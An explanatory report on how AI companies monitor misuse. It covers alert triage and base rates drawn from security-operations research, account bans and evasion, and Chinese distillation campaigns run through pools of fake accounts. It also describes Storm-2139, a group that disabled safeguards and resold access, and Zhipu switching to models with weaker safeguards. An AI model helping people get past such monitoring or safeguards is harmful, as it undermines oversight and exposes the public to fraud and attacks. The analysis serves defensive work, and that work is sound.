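Companies mostly share indicators, which are traces such as web domains, internet addresses and account names. These help other companies find more accounts belonging to a known operation. They are of little use against an unknown user, and they do not show whether an ambiguous request was innocent.

Published reports can also connect cases, but slowly. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had linked both to the same actor, and credited Anthropic's detailed report for the discovery. The companies may also have exchanged information privately, but a shared record would immediately reveal a repeat offender who could otherwise go unnoticed across two years of separate records.

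Privacy limits sharing because the most informative evidence is often the conversation itself, which may contain details about other people. Sharing some information could also endanger the users. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers' institutions and countries from its biological cases for this reason, although it shared findings from the chikungunya investigation with authorities and affected companies. AI also lacks a widely adopted system for recording near misses, which Sidhu and colleagues contrast with the practice in established high-risk industries.

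Companies also have a reputation to protect. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that press coverage of Anthropic's report might dwell on the misuse and ignore that the company had found and stopped it. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) quotes his prediction that companies will stop disclosing such cases unless someone rewards or requires disclosure.

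### Estimating what nobody caught

The published cases are the ones that companies caught and chose to describe. Anthropic calls its examples the most notable and novel, not typical, and Martin points out that the company's report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. If the next report has more cases, the reason could be more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

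Published cases may also overrepresent careless people. According to OpenAI, some fraudsters in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but then named their institutions and roles in their conversations. The evidence in these accounts was clear once somebody read it, so signals of misuse are not always weak. But more careful users may have left no such evidence, and the reports don't show how many of them there are.

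A better estimate would start with cases discovered by someone outside the company. Suppose police find 200 accounts on seized devices whose owners had used a chatbot for fraud. If the company had flagged 60 of those accounts and staff had read 45 of the flags, then detection missed 140 accounts and 15 flags went unread. The company's responses to the other 45 would show how well staff made decisions about the flags they read. This sample would also be biased, since it would include only people the police had caught. Victims' reports would cover more offenders, but victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, let alone which company's.

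Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's February 2026 report includes such a comparison, though both companies have had opportunities to make one. The FBI issued a public warning about a scam network that used ChatGPT and impersonated law firms and the FBI's internet crime centre. OpenAI cites the warning but does not say whether it had flagged the accounts before the FBI issued it. In another case, which OpenAI reported in October 2025, scammers happened to send one of their ChatGPT-written text messages to an OpenAI investigator. Chance finds like this can expose individual operations, but they are too few to estimate a detection rate.

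Anthropic has come closer to measuring what its monitoring misses by searching its own past records. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic did not publish how many of them its systems had already flagged, the figure needed to judge its detection. The search also started with users Anthropic could already connect to those institutions, and it could not recover conversations that nobody had stored.

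Planted test accounts would avoid some of these problems. Authorised testers could stage both clear and ambiguous conversations, then record which ones were flagged and how long each flag waited for a reader. Because the testers would know the right answers, they could measure detection and triage separately without reading real users' messages. The outside researchers who posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland tested only how OpenAI responds to user reports. Neither company's 2026 threat report describes testing its user monitoring this way. Even a good test would measure only the misuse that testers thought to imitate, and it would miss anything done on a privately run model.

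## Sorting alerts when reviewers are few: evidence from security operations

When a company flags serious misuse, its staff still have to find that flag among many raised by innocent activity. AI companies publish little about how well they do this, but researchers have studied a similar job in computer security for more than 25 years. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule, for example when a machine tries hundreds of passwords. First-line analysts then decide which alerts to dismiss and which to pass on for investigation. Many SOCs work around the clock, typically with only two to ten staff.

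### Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alerts

Precision depends on the base rate, b, and on two features of the detector. The detection rate, d, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Correct flags therefore make up b × d of everything monitored, and false flags make up (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

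precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If b is tiny, even a small f can produce far more false flags than correct ones. People tend to overlook this when they hear that a test is 99% accurate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% would be. The detection rate matters much less. Reducing it from 100% to 70% in the first example lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such a system can do more than missed intrusions do.

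The numbers are even less favourable for rare and dangerous chatbot conversations. Suppose a company scans 100 million conversations, of which 100 are truly dangerous, using a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 100,000. Reading all the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

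A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows the effect of having a second detector of equal quality examine everything the first one flagged, both when their mistakes are unrelated and when they share some.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
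| After an independent second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| After a second check that 5% of the harmless flags also fool | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The last row is closer to what a company should expect. Two classifiers that read the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes, so if the first wrongly flags a murder scene from a novel, the second may well do the same. The 0.1% error rate also applies to harmless conversations in general, while the only harmless conversations that reach the second classifier are those the first has already wrongly flagged.

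Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they can see what the software decided. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that some analysts justified their verdicts by repeating the name of the alert or copying the software's output. A second check adds more when it uses information that the first did not have, as when OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.

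### What the unwanted alerts turn out to be

Security analysts regard some unwanted alerts as correct detections. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. They recruited participants through senior managers, so the sample was not random. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched activity that turned out to be legitimate. For example, outdated versions of Java set off many accurate alerts at companies that had knowingly chosen to keep using them.

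The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives among alarms at their SOC. The paper concluded that most of these were benign triggers. Survey answers varied widely, with one respondent finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated and another in 50 of every 200. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI system for triage, nevertheless cites the 99% figure as a finding of "empirical studies", although it also gives industry estimates of 40–45%.

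In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations center of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where nine staff protect a network with more than 17,000 active users. The data include 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and reports on 227 successful attacks from 2002 to 2022. Only 11 of those attacks happened in the years covered by the alerts.

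Researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, or about 0.01%. Failed attacks caused 27%, benign triggers caused 49%, and the researchers could not confidently explain the remaining 24%.

More than a quarter of the alerts came from real attackers, so the 0.01% figure does not mean that 99.99% were false alarms. The figure is also based on only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts because the intruder used a captured server to scan and attack many other machines. If that intruder had set off a single alert, the share would have been about 80 times smaller, although the SOC would have faced the same number of attacks. For rare events, the share of alerts that are real can therefore depend more on how many alerts each attacker sets off than on the quality of the detector.

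The study also found that in four of the 11 attacks, the SOC learned of the problem from users, outside parties or other tools rather than from its network alerts. Those alerts worked best against conspicuous activity, such as an intruder scanning other machines, and poorly when someone with a stolen password quietly copied a few files.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

The supercomputing centre blocked some suspicious traffic automatically, which dealt with 45% of its alerts but left about 13,800 a day. If all nine staff had worked every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

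A team in this position can let the queue grow, but the delays soon become very long. If the invented safety team, with 10,000 flags a week and time to review 2,000, read every flag in order of arrival, 32,000 would be waiting after four weeks. A new flag would then wait 16 weeks for review, so the team would learn about new threats months late.

More of the attacks on the supercomputing centre began outside normal working hours than within them. Its SOC operates around the clock, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. Fewer people were on duty at night and at weekends, so evidence probably sat unread until more of them arrived.

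Analysts usually keep the queue from growing by skipping alerts that look unimportant. This works if the alerts are ranked well, but a weak early warning is easy to skip. In the month before the attack that produced 1,101 alerts, the same internet address scanned the centre's machines on five different days and raised five alerts. These would have been hard to pick out among the tens of thousands of others each day. Analysts can also pass doubtful cases on. Alahmadi and colleagues heard that staff at outsourced SOCs report many doubtful alarms to their clients for fear of missing something, which leaves the clients to check them.

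Analysts can also stop the alerts from appearing. If a backup program keeps setting off a rule, an analyst can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores that program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced such changes over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The paper estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may have been sensible, but adding one brings immediate relief from noise, while nobody has an urgent reason to remove it.

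Suppressing alerts can also hide the cause of a failure. An organisation may narrow a detection rule only because it has too few people to read the results. If an attack later fits the exclusion, no alert appears, and an investigator will probably conclude that detection failed. The same confusion would arise if an AI company raised a classifier's threshold to keep its review queue manageable. Its records would show few unread flags and much undetected misuse, even though the original problem was a shortage of reviewers.

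### Is alert fatigue real?

Many people blame missed attacks on alert fatigue, the decline in attention and care among people who must handle many alerts, most of them false. This explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is about how the work feels. Axelsson stated as a belief, not a finding, that low precision would teach staff to ignore every alarm, even when they had time to check them all. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 12 of the 20 practitioners agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming, but their answers don't measure how often they made mistakes.

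Some researchers also use "alert fatigue" to describe an overloaded SOC. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, says alert fatigue emerges when the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false-positive rate or the growth of the queue exceeds what a SOC can tolerate. By that definition, an understaffed SOC can have alert fatigue even if every analyst is attentive. The difference matters because hiring more analysts would shorten the queue but might not restore the attention of those who have learned to expect false alarms.

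Moosmann and colleagues measured performance directly by giving 12 analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six cases from its past alerts with their normal tools. The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Dismissing every case would have scored 67%, because four of the six were false alarms. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts, so they missed them about a fifth of the time, even with around five minutes per case.

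The analysts' explanations were much worse than their decisions. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct reason. For example, eleven analysts rightly dismissed alerts caused by a software developer's ordinary work, but just one could explain why the alerts were harmless. Several complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was available in the logs or in a database of the company's equipment. Making correct decisions without being able to explain them would be a serious weakness at an AI company, where a reviewer may have to defend a ban on appeal or tell the police why a user seems dangerous.

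Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the practical bottleneck is how information is presented, not its volume. Their results support the claim about presentation better than the claim about volume. Every analyst had the same six cases, so the study could not show what happens when the number of alerts rises.

The experiment in *Cry Wolf* (2020) tested whether people judge alerts differently when more of them are false. It randomly assigned 51 people to judge 50 alerts each, of which either 50% or 86% were false. Half of the participants finished within about 16 minutes, but SOC managers worry about the effect of months of false alarms. None of these studies followed people for that long, so the evidence that analysts have too little time is stronger than the evidence that they stop paying attention.

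### A correct alert that waited 58 hours

A breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, shows the harm slow triage can do. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, described the breach in *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). On 22 March 2023, an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the device.

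The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the attacker gained access to an administrator account within four hours, so a response within the one-hour target could have prevented much of the damage. The attacker later stole data about 6.6 million people and locked staff out of Capita's systems.

The delay was part of a pattern. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) records that Capita had consistently missed its response targets since at least September 2022, and the regulator found that the SOC was understaffed. Capita admitted the failings and, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, doubled the number of analysts after the attack.

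Detection worked in this case because the alert was correct, early and marked as urgent, but triage failed. Staffing was a management decision, so the failure was also a matter of incentives. The published findings do not establish whether anyone had grown tired of false alarms. Capita had also left a weakness in its administrator accounts unfixed despite at least three earlier warnings, so better triage was not the only defence missing.

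People more often cite the 2013 breach at Target, a US retailer, in which thieves stole the data of as many as 110 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's official account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), concluded that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings". However, Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) points out that the committee's staff relied on information that others had already reported. The staff wrote only that Target's software "reportedly" detected the malware, in a passage quoted in the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*. The Capita findings are firmer because the regulator did its own investigation and Capita admitted the failings.

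### What AI-assisted triage achieves

Language models can now do some of the first-line work. In CORTEX, one AI agent chooses how to investigate an alert, others gather evidence from logs and other sources, and another uses the evidence to reach a decision. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested how well individual models could separate real attacks from false alarms. On a set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, GPT-5 was right 98 times and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96 times. On a second set, Claude recognised 4 of 5 real attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms.

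These sets contained a far higher share of real attacks than a SOC would see. In the first set, Claude misjudged 8% of the false alarms. At that rate, it would pass on about 1,100 of the supercomputing centre's 13,800 daily alerts, and nearly all of those would be unrelated to a successful attack. This would still help greatly, because the nine staff would have almost four minutes for each remaining alert instead of 19 seconds.

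GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 50 false alarms in the first set, but 50 is too few to establish how it would perform on thousands. A model that wrongly escalated 6% of false alarms would have about a 5% chance of dismissing all 50. Both models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

Tests that require more investigation are beginning to appear. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an AI agent starts with one alert and must search a SOC's records for evidence, much as an analyst would. The paper describes using such agents for reliable first-line triage as largely unexplored.

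Results from anti-money-laundering work, a neighbouring field, also suggest caution. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) had a language model sort artificial money-laundering alerts and cite evidence for each decision. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.62 for escalating alerts. A system would get this score if it caught 62% of the cases worth escalating and was right about 62% of those it escalated.

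Faster triage also sends work to a slower stage, investigation. Staff at the supercomputing centre discovered about two-thirds of attacks on the day they began, but investigations took an average of 53 days in the 28 cases with usable dates. Most attacks required at least two analysts. If AI clears away false alerts, it frees people for these investigations, but it also gives them more to investigate if it finds attacks that staff used to miss. Kath and colleagues found something similar in the labelling of abusive content, where automation often shifted human judgment to another task instead of removing the need for it.

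Delegating triage to AI also creates a new kind of hidden error, because an alert that a model wrongly dismisses looks closed, while one that an analyst had no time to read stays in the queue. Rereading a random sample of dismissed alerts would rarely expose the mistake if only one in 13,000 is linked to a successful attack. Planted cases are a better test. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for inserting artificial attacks into a SOC's data to measure how accurately analysts identify and investigate them. The same method could test an AI system, much as planted accounts can test an AI company's monitoring.

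### What applies to AI misuse teams

The base-rate calculation applies to any search for something rare, including AI companies' searches for misuse. Benign triggers are also likely to be common, since a novelist, a security tester and a worried parent may all write things that a classifier should flag. If innocent and dangerous users write the same words, training the classifier on more examples will not help much, and reviewers will need to look at the context.

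SOC analysts can find that context more easily. One team that Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed noticed a large amount of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Once a SOC knows about such a tool, it can set its software to ignore that traffic. A reviewer at an AI company usually knows the user only through an account and its conversations. The company also cannot safely exempt everyone who claims to be writing a novel, because a person planning violence can make the same claim.

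Failed attempts matter more to an AI company than to a SOC. A SOC can often ignore an attack that its defences have stopped, which is why Yang and colleagues counted failed attacks separately from successful ones. An AI company may want to ban a user who asked for help with an attack, even if the model refused. The share of its flags that justify some action could therefore be larger than the 0.01% figure suggests, although few might justify a call to the police.

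Mistakes can also do more harm at an AI company than at the supercomputing centre. Nearly 40% of the alerts that the centre handled automatically turned out to be benign triggers, which it could accept because temporarily blocking an internet address usually does little harm. An AI company can automate a brief block on a request for the same reason, but a mistaken ban can cut people off from their work, and a mistaken report can bring police to someone's door. The most serious decisions are therefore the hardest to automate and will continue to depend on a limited number of people.

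AI companies also learn less from their failures. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the supercomputing centre's machines, the SOC wrote a new rule, which later caught someone else doing the same. The centre could do this because the damage happened on its own computers. When someone uses a chatbot to prepare a crime, the harm usually happens elsewhere, and the company may never find out that it wrongly dismissed a flag.

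## What banning an account achieves

A ban ends a user's access through one account. The user also loses the conversations saved there, any remaining subscription and the good standing from a long, uneventful history. The company may refuse the same payment card or phone number in future. The user still has their plans and whatever they have already copied, and can switch to another company's model or run one privately. After Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, for example, the surveillance system designed with Claude could still run on local models.

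### When it pays to come back

A banned user who cares only about gain will open a new account if:

value of access per day × days until the next ban > cost of a new account

Suppose a reseller earns $4 a day from an account that costs $12 to set up. If the company takes ten days to find and ban it, the account earns $40, so the reseller opens another. The company can make this unprofitable by banning accounts sooner, making them more expensive to open, or both.

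| Days until the next ban | Account cost above which returning loses money |
|---|---|
| 10 | $40 |
| 5 | $20 |
| 3 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 |

Faster detection and more expensive accounts are therefore substitutes. For this reseller, shortening an account's life by one day has the same effect as adding $4 to its cost. A company can either find misuse sooner or make sign-up harder, so keeping sign-up easy requires faster detection.

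The value of access depends on the alternatives. If the reseller could earn $3 a day by selling a competitor's model, coming back is worth only $1 a day more, or $10 over ten days. That is less than the $12 a new account costs, so the reseller switches. The first company would then record a successful ban, even though the reselling had continued with the competitor's model.

The formula fits people who misuse AI as a business. They can also change the numbers in it, for instance by spreading their work over more accounts so that each looks ordinary and lasts longer. Someone set on violence, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who had a second account, is unlikely to consider a cost of a few dollars.

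A phone number adds very little to the cost of an account. Many online services text a code to new users to check that their phone number works, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply to buyers. At the US price, the reseller would recover the cost of the number in about an hour and a half. Some numbers don't work, though. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to block.

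### Documented returns

AI companies do not publish how many banned users return, but researchers have studied the question on Wikipedia. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, found 8,551 cases in which the same person or group opened a new account after a ban and had that one banned too. Half returned within about five days. The second account typically lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 for the first. Including later attempts, there were 32,661 returns, or nearly four for each person or group. A Wikipedia account is free, so even a short-lived one can be worth opening.

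The sample includes only people whom moderators caught twice. It leaves out those who came back and behaved well, and those who came back unnoticed. The second group may be large, since moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders, according to Reddit figures cited by Niverthi and colleagues.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that "Stop News", the Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write scene descriptions for video generators, had returned. OpenAI had first disrupted it a year earlier. The operators again wrote for the same fake African and British news sites, but they generated far fewer images and more scripts for short videos. They also wrote advertisements for businesses such as unlicensed online gambling, which suggests that a marketing company runs the operation and produces propaganda for hire. Such a company may treat a ban as a routine business expense.

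The returning operation had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further. This does not show that the first ban reduced the operation's reach. Later research found that the original campaign's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its assessment of that campaign's impact.

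The largest documented cases of banned users returning involve distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Many developers legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude. According to its September 2026 report, operators affiliated with Alibaba used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Those accounts were already open, so the operators did not have to pay for new ones before continuing.

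At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If each exchange were worth one cent to Alibaba, each account would yield $8.50 of value a day. If an account cost $5, Anthropic would have to ban it within about 14 hours for Alibaba to lose money on it.

Exposure did not end the copying either. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges. All three appear again in the September report, which attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot for May to July and over 12 million to DeepSeek for two weeks in July. Alibaba's numbers rose as well. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* that Anthropic told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic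 later counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July. Better detection may explain some of these increases, but the companies had not stopped.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of such campaigns. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, sent about 770,000 exchanges through a copying system in ten days while rotating among only 273 accounts. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts for about 400,000 requests. If a company judged its enforcement by the number of accounts closed, Xiaomi's campaign would look several times larger than Zhipu's.

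### Can a ban deter anyone?

Deterrence means that people avoid an offence because they fear the consequences. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence from criminal justice and concludes that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. A careful study in Florida found no clear drop in offending at age 18, when young people begin to face much harsher adult courts. By contrast, when researchers doubled police patrols in high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

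These results seem to favour AI companies, which can watch for misuse far more continuously than the police can patrol a street. But Nagin adds that certainty deters only if it leads to a "distasteful consequence". He cites a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay. That penalty was small compared with a long prison sentence, but people still wanted to avoid it.

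A ban can deter someone who has something to lose. An engineer whose job depends on Claude, or a student with two years of saved work, may take great care to avoid one. A fraudster with a box of SIM cards loses only the price of another account. Nagin also notes that someone who is arrested can lose a job or the respect of family and friends, even if the formal penalty is light. The owner of an anonymous account can avoid these losses because nobody else has to find out about the ban.

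If each ban also brought a 1% chance of a $5,000 penalty, the reseller would expect to lose another $50, which is more than the $28 profit on each account. A certain loss of $50 would reduce expected profit by the same amount, but Nagin's evidence suggests that it would probably deter resellers more. A company might therefore deter resellers more by making moderate losses likely, such as forfeited prepaid credit, than by threatening a small chance of a very large penalty. Forfeiture would also punish any customer the company banned by mistake.

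Police also prevent crime just by being visible, because people who see an officer may decide not to offend. Nagin considers this the main way that policing deters crime. Blocking a harmful request has a somewhat similar effect when the block is immediate, because the user learns right away that the attempt will fail. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, specifically because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

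The findings of the policing studies may not hold for AI. The extra patrols pushed little crime into neighbouring streets, but a chatbot user can switch services in minutes. The effect of visible policing also depends on the crime. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less, and much AI misuse resembles fraud more than robbery.

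### What happens when social networks remove people

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 removals of 101 influencers, comparing them with influencers whom platforms removed later. After 12 months, removal had reduced Google searches for the removed influencers by an estimated 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages by an estimated 43%. These figures measure interest across the web, so any audience they gained on other platforms did not make up for the loss. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

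Banned users who move to another platform can become more concentrated there. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found that on Gettr, a smaller rival to Twitter, users whom Twitter had banned were five times as active as similar users who still had Twitter accounts, and more of them stayed. Some of this gap may exist because the banned users had fewer other places to post.

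*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two Reddit communities to new sites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities shrank and attracted fewer newcomers. Members on the new sites posted more often on average, but mainly because the most active people were the ones who had moved. Individuals whom the researchers could trace posted less than before. One community, which supported Donald Trump, became more hostile.

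Bans can also harm the site that people move to. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) found that toxicity on the alternative site Voat doubled as people from banned Reddit communities arrived, although few of them became central members.

Even a coordinated effort may fail to remove committed people. In 2022 several technology companies withdrew services from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that the forum went offline several times but returned within weeks, with about half its former activity. Around 87% of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. The authors doubt such disruption is very effective unless someone arrests, legally restrains or otherwise deters the people who keep a forum running.

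Only part of this applies to chatbots. An influencer banned from a large platform loses an audience that is hard to rebuild elsewhere, but a person banned for using a chatbot to write malware needs only another model that is good enough. The 63% fall in searches is therefore a poor guide to what AI bans achieve. The split between casual and committed users is more likely to apply to chatbots, because it depends on how much people want to continue.

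### Why bans can still help

Bans can reduce misuse even if many people return. On Wikipedia, malicious users who did not come back after a ban had typically been active for only four hours and made three edits, while those who returned had been active for 18 days and made 15 edits. This is a correlation, and some of the casual vandals might have stopped anyway, but it suggests that a ban is often enough to stop people who were not very committed.

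A ban also interrupts people who return. Someone who followed the Wikipedia medians, with three and a half days on a new account and then almost five days without one, would be active about 42% of the time. Such interruptions could seriously harm a scam that depends on daily contact with its victims, but they would do little against the ShinyHunters attackers who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

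Returning after a ban takes work as well as money. OpenAI observed that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour to avoid being caught again. After WhatsApp banned the "investment groups" of one scam centre, probably in Cambodia, the centre's staff used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the ban on a competitor's false reports. They had to explain the groups' disappearance to victims whose trust they had spent time building. Some victims may have become suspicious, though OpenAI does not report how many stopped paying.

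Companies could measure these effects with records they already have. For each type of misuse, they could publish the share of banned users they link to a new account within 90 days, how long those new accounts last, and how much misuse each person commits before and after the ban. The main difficulty is that detected returns could fall because people stopped coming back or because they learned to avoid detection.

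A randomised trial would help show what a ban achieves. A company could take minor cases that it would normally punish in different ways and randomly assign each one to a warning, a 30-day suspension or a permanent ban. If reviewers looked equally hard for later misuse in all three groups, comparing the groups would show how much more misuse, if any, the harsher penalties prevented. The company could not ethically do this with someone who seemed about to hurt people. To learn whether misuse had moved elsewhere, it would also need competitors to check whether the same people had joined their services.

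### Stronger measures and their costs

Identity checks make it harder to open a new account and easier to recognise a returning user. Anthropic can require a check when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, so most customers don't have to show a document. But criminals can use stolen documents or pay other people to pass the checks, while some honest users lack a suitable document or have good reason to fear handing one over. Niverthi and colleagues point out that Wikipedia does not demand personal details, partly because exposure could endanger some contributors.

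Under vetted access, the company assesses users before they can use a sensitive capability, instead of afterwards, as is usual. Anthropic argues for this in advanced biology, where it says a classifier cannot reliably tell a drug developer from someone making a toxin. It also reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. That is consistent with the argument, although copiers may have found the public models good enough. Vetting takes staff time and may shut out independent scientists or small institutions that cannot easily prove their purpose. A vetted customer's access key can also be stolen, and a customer at a reputable institution can still intend misuse.

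Linking accounts lets a company ban a whole pool before its owner can switch to the spares. Shared payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use can link accounts, but two strangers may use the same office network. On Wikipedia, Niverthi and colleagues trained a model to compare new accounts with banned ones after three edits. Given one returning user and one innocent newcomer, it would score the returning user higher about 85% of the time. That could help moderators decide which accounts to check first, but it is far too inaccurate for automatic bans because innocent newcomers greatly outnumber returning offenders.

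Warnings do less harm than bans and are easier to reverse. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which Nagin describes, police told gang members that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang. Many cities copied the approach, and later evaluations often found smaller effects than first reported. An AI company could similarly tell a user what conduct it had noticed and what would happen next time. A careless customer could then stop without losing any work, but a criminal would learn that the company was watching and could move to another account. A warning is therefore a bad choice when investigators are still tracing a network.

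A civil suit can reach the people behind the accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the company's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members used customers' login details that had been exposed online to enter AI services such as its Azure OpenAI Service, disabled safeguards and resold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website important to the operation. Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

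Microsoft considers the suit a powerful deterrent. Its evidence is that members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and what might happen to them, and that several suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame others. These reactions show that the suit worried members, which an account ban might not have done, but they don't show that members stopped or that other groups held back. The suit also led people in the group's channels to publish personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, including photographs. A judgment from an American court may be hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

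### The burden on legitimate users

Faster bans and costlier accounts may discourage a reseller equally, but they affect innocent people differently. Suppose a service has 10 million legitimate users. If it bans accounts sooner by acting on weaker evidence, and wrongly bans another 0.1% of these users, 10,000 more people lose their accounts. If it instead adds $5 to the cost of joining, no more users are banned by mistake, but legitimate users pay $50 million in total, and some people cannot afford to join. Requiring identity checks only from suspicious accounts would affect fewer people, but travellers and others who share a network with offenders could face repeated checks.

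Mistaken bans also tend to do the most harm to the people a ban could most easily deter, because they have the most to lose. Better linking of accounts can make this worse, because a mistake on one account then spreads to others, and an honest user can't escape it by opening a new one.

The harm from a mistake also depends on how long it lasts. A company can block a dangerous request immediately, limit the account while a person reviews the case, and impose a permanent ban only after the review. It could also let suspended users download their own harmless files, so a small business could keep working during an appeal. Both steps need reviewers, and if appeals wait behind a long queue of flags, a temporary restriction can harm an innocent customer as much as a ban.

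## Deciding whether to tell the police

A company cannot take back a report to the police the way it can reverse a mistaken ban. Once officers have a user's conversation, they decide whether to visit, search or arrest that person. A decision not to report can be just as hard to undo if the user goes on to attack someone. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

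### The Tumbler Ridge case

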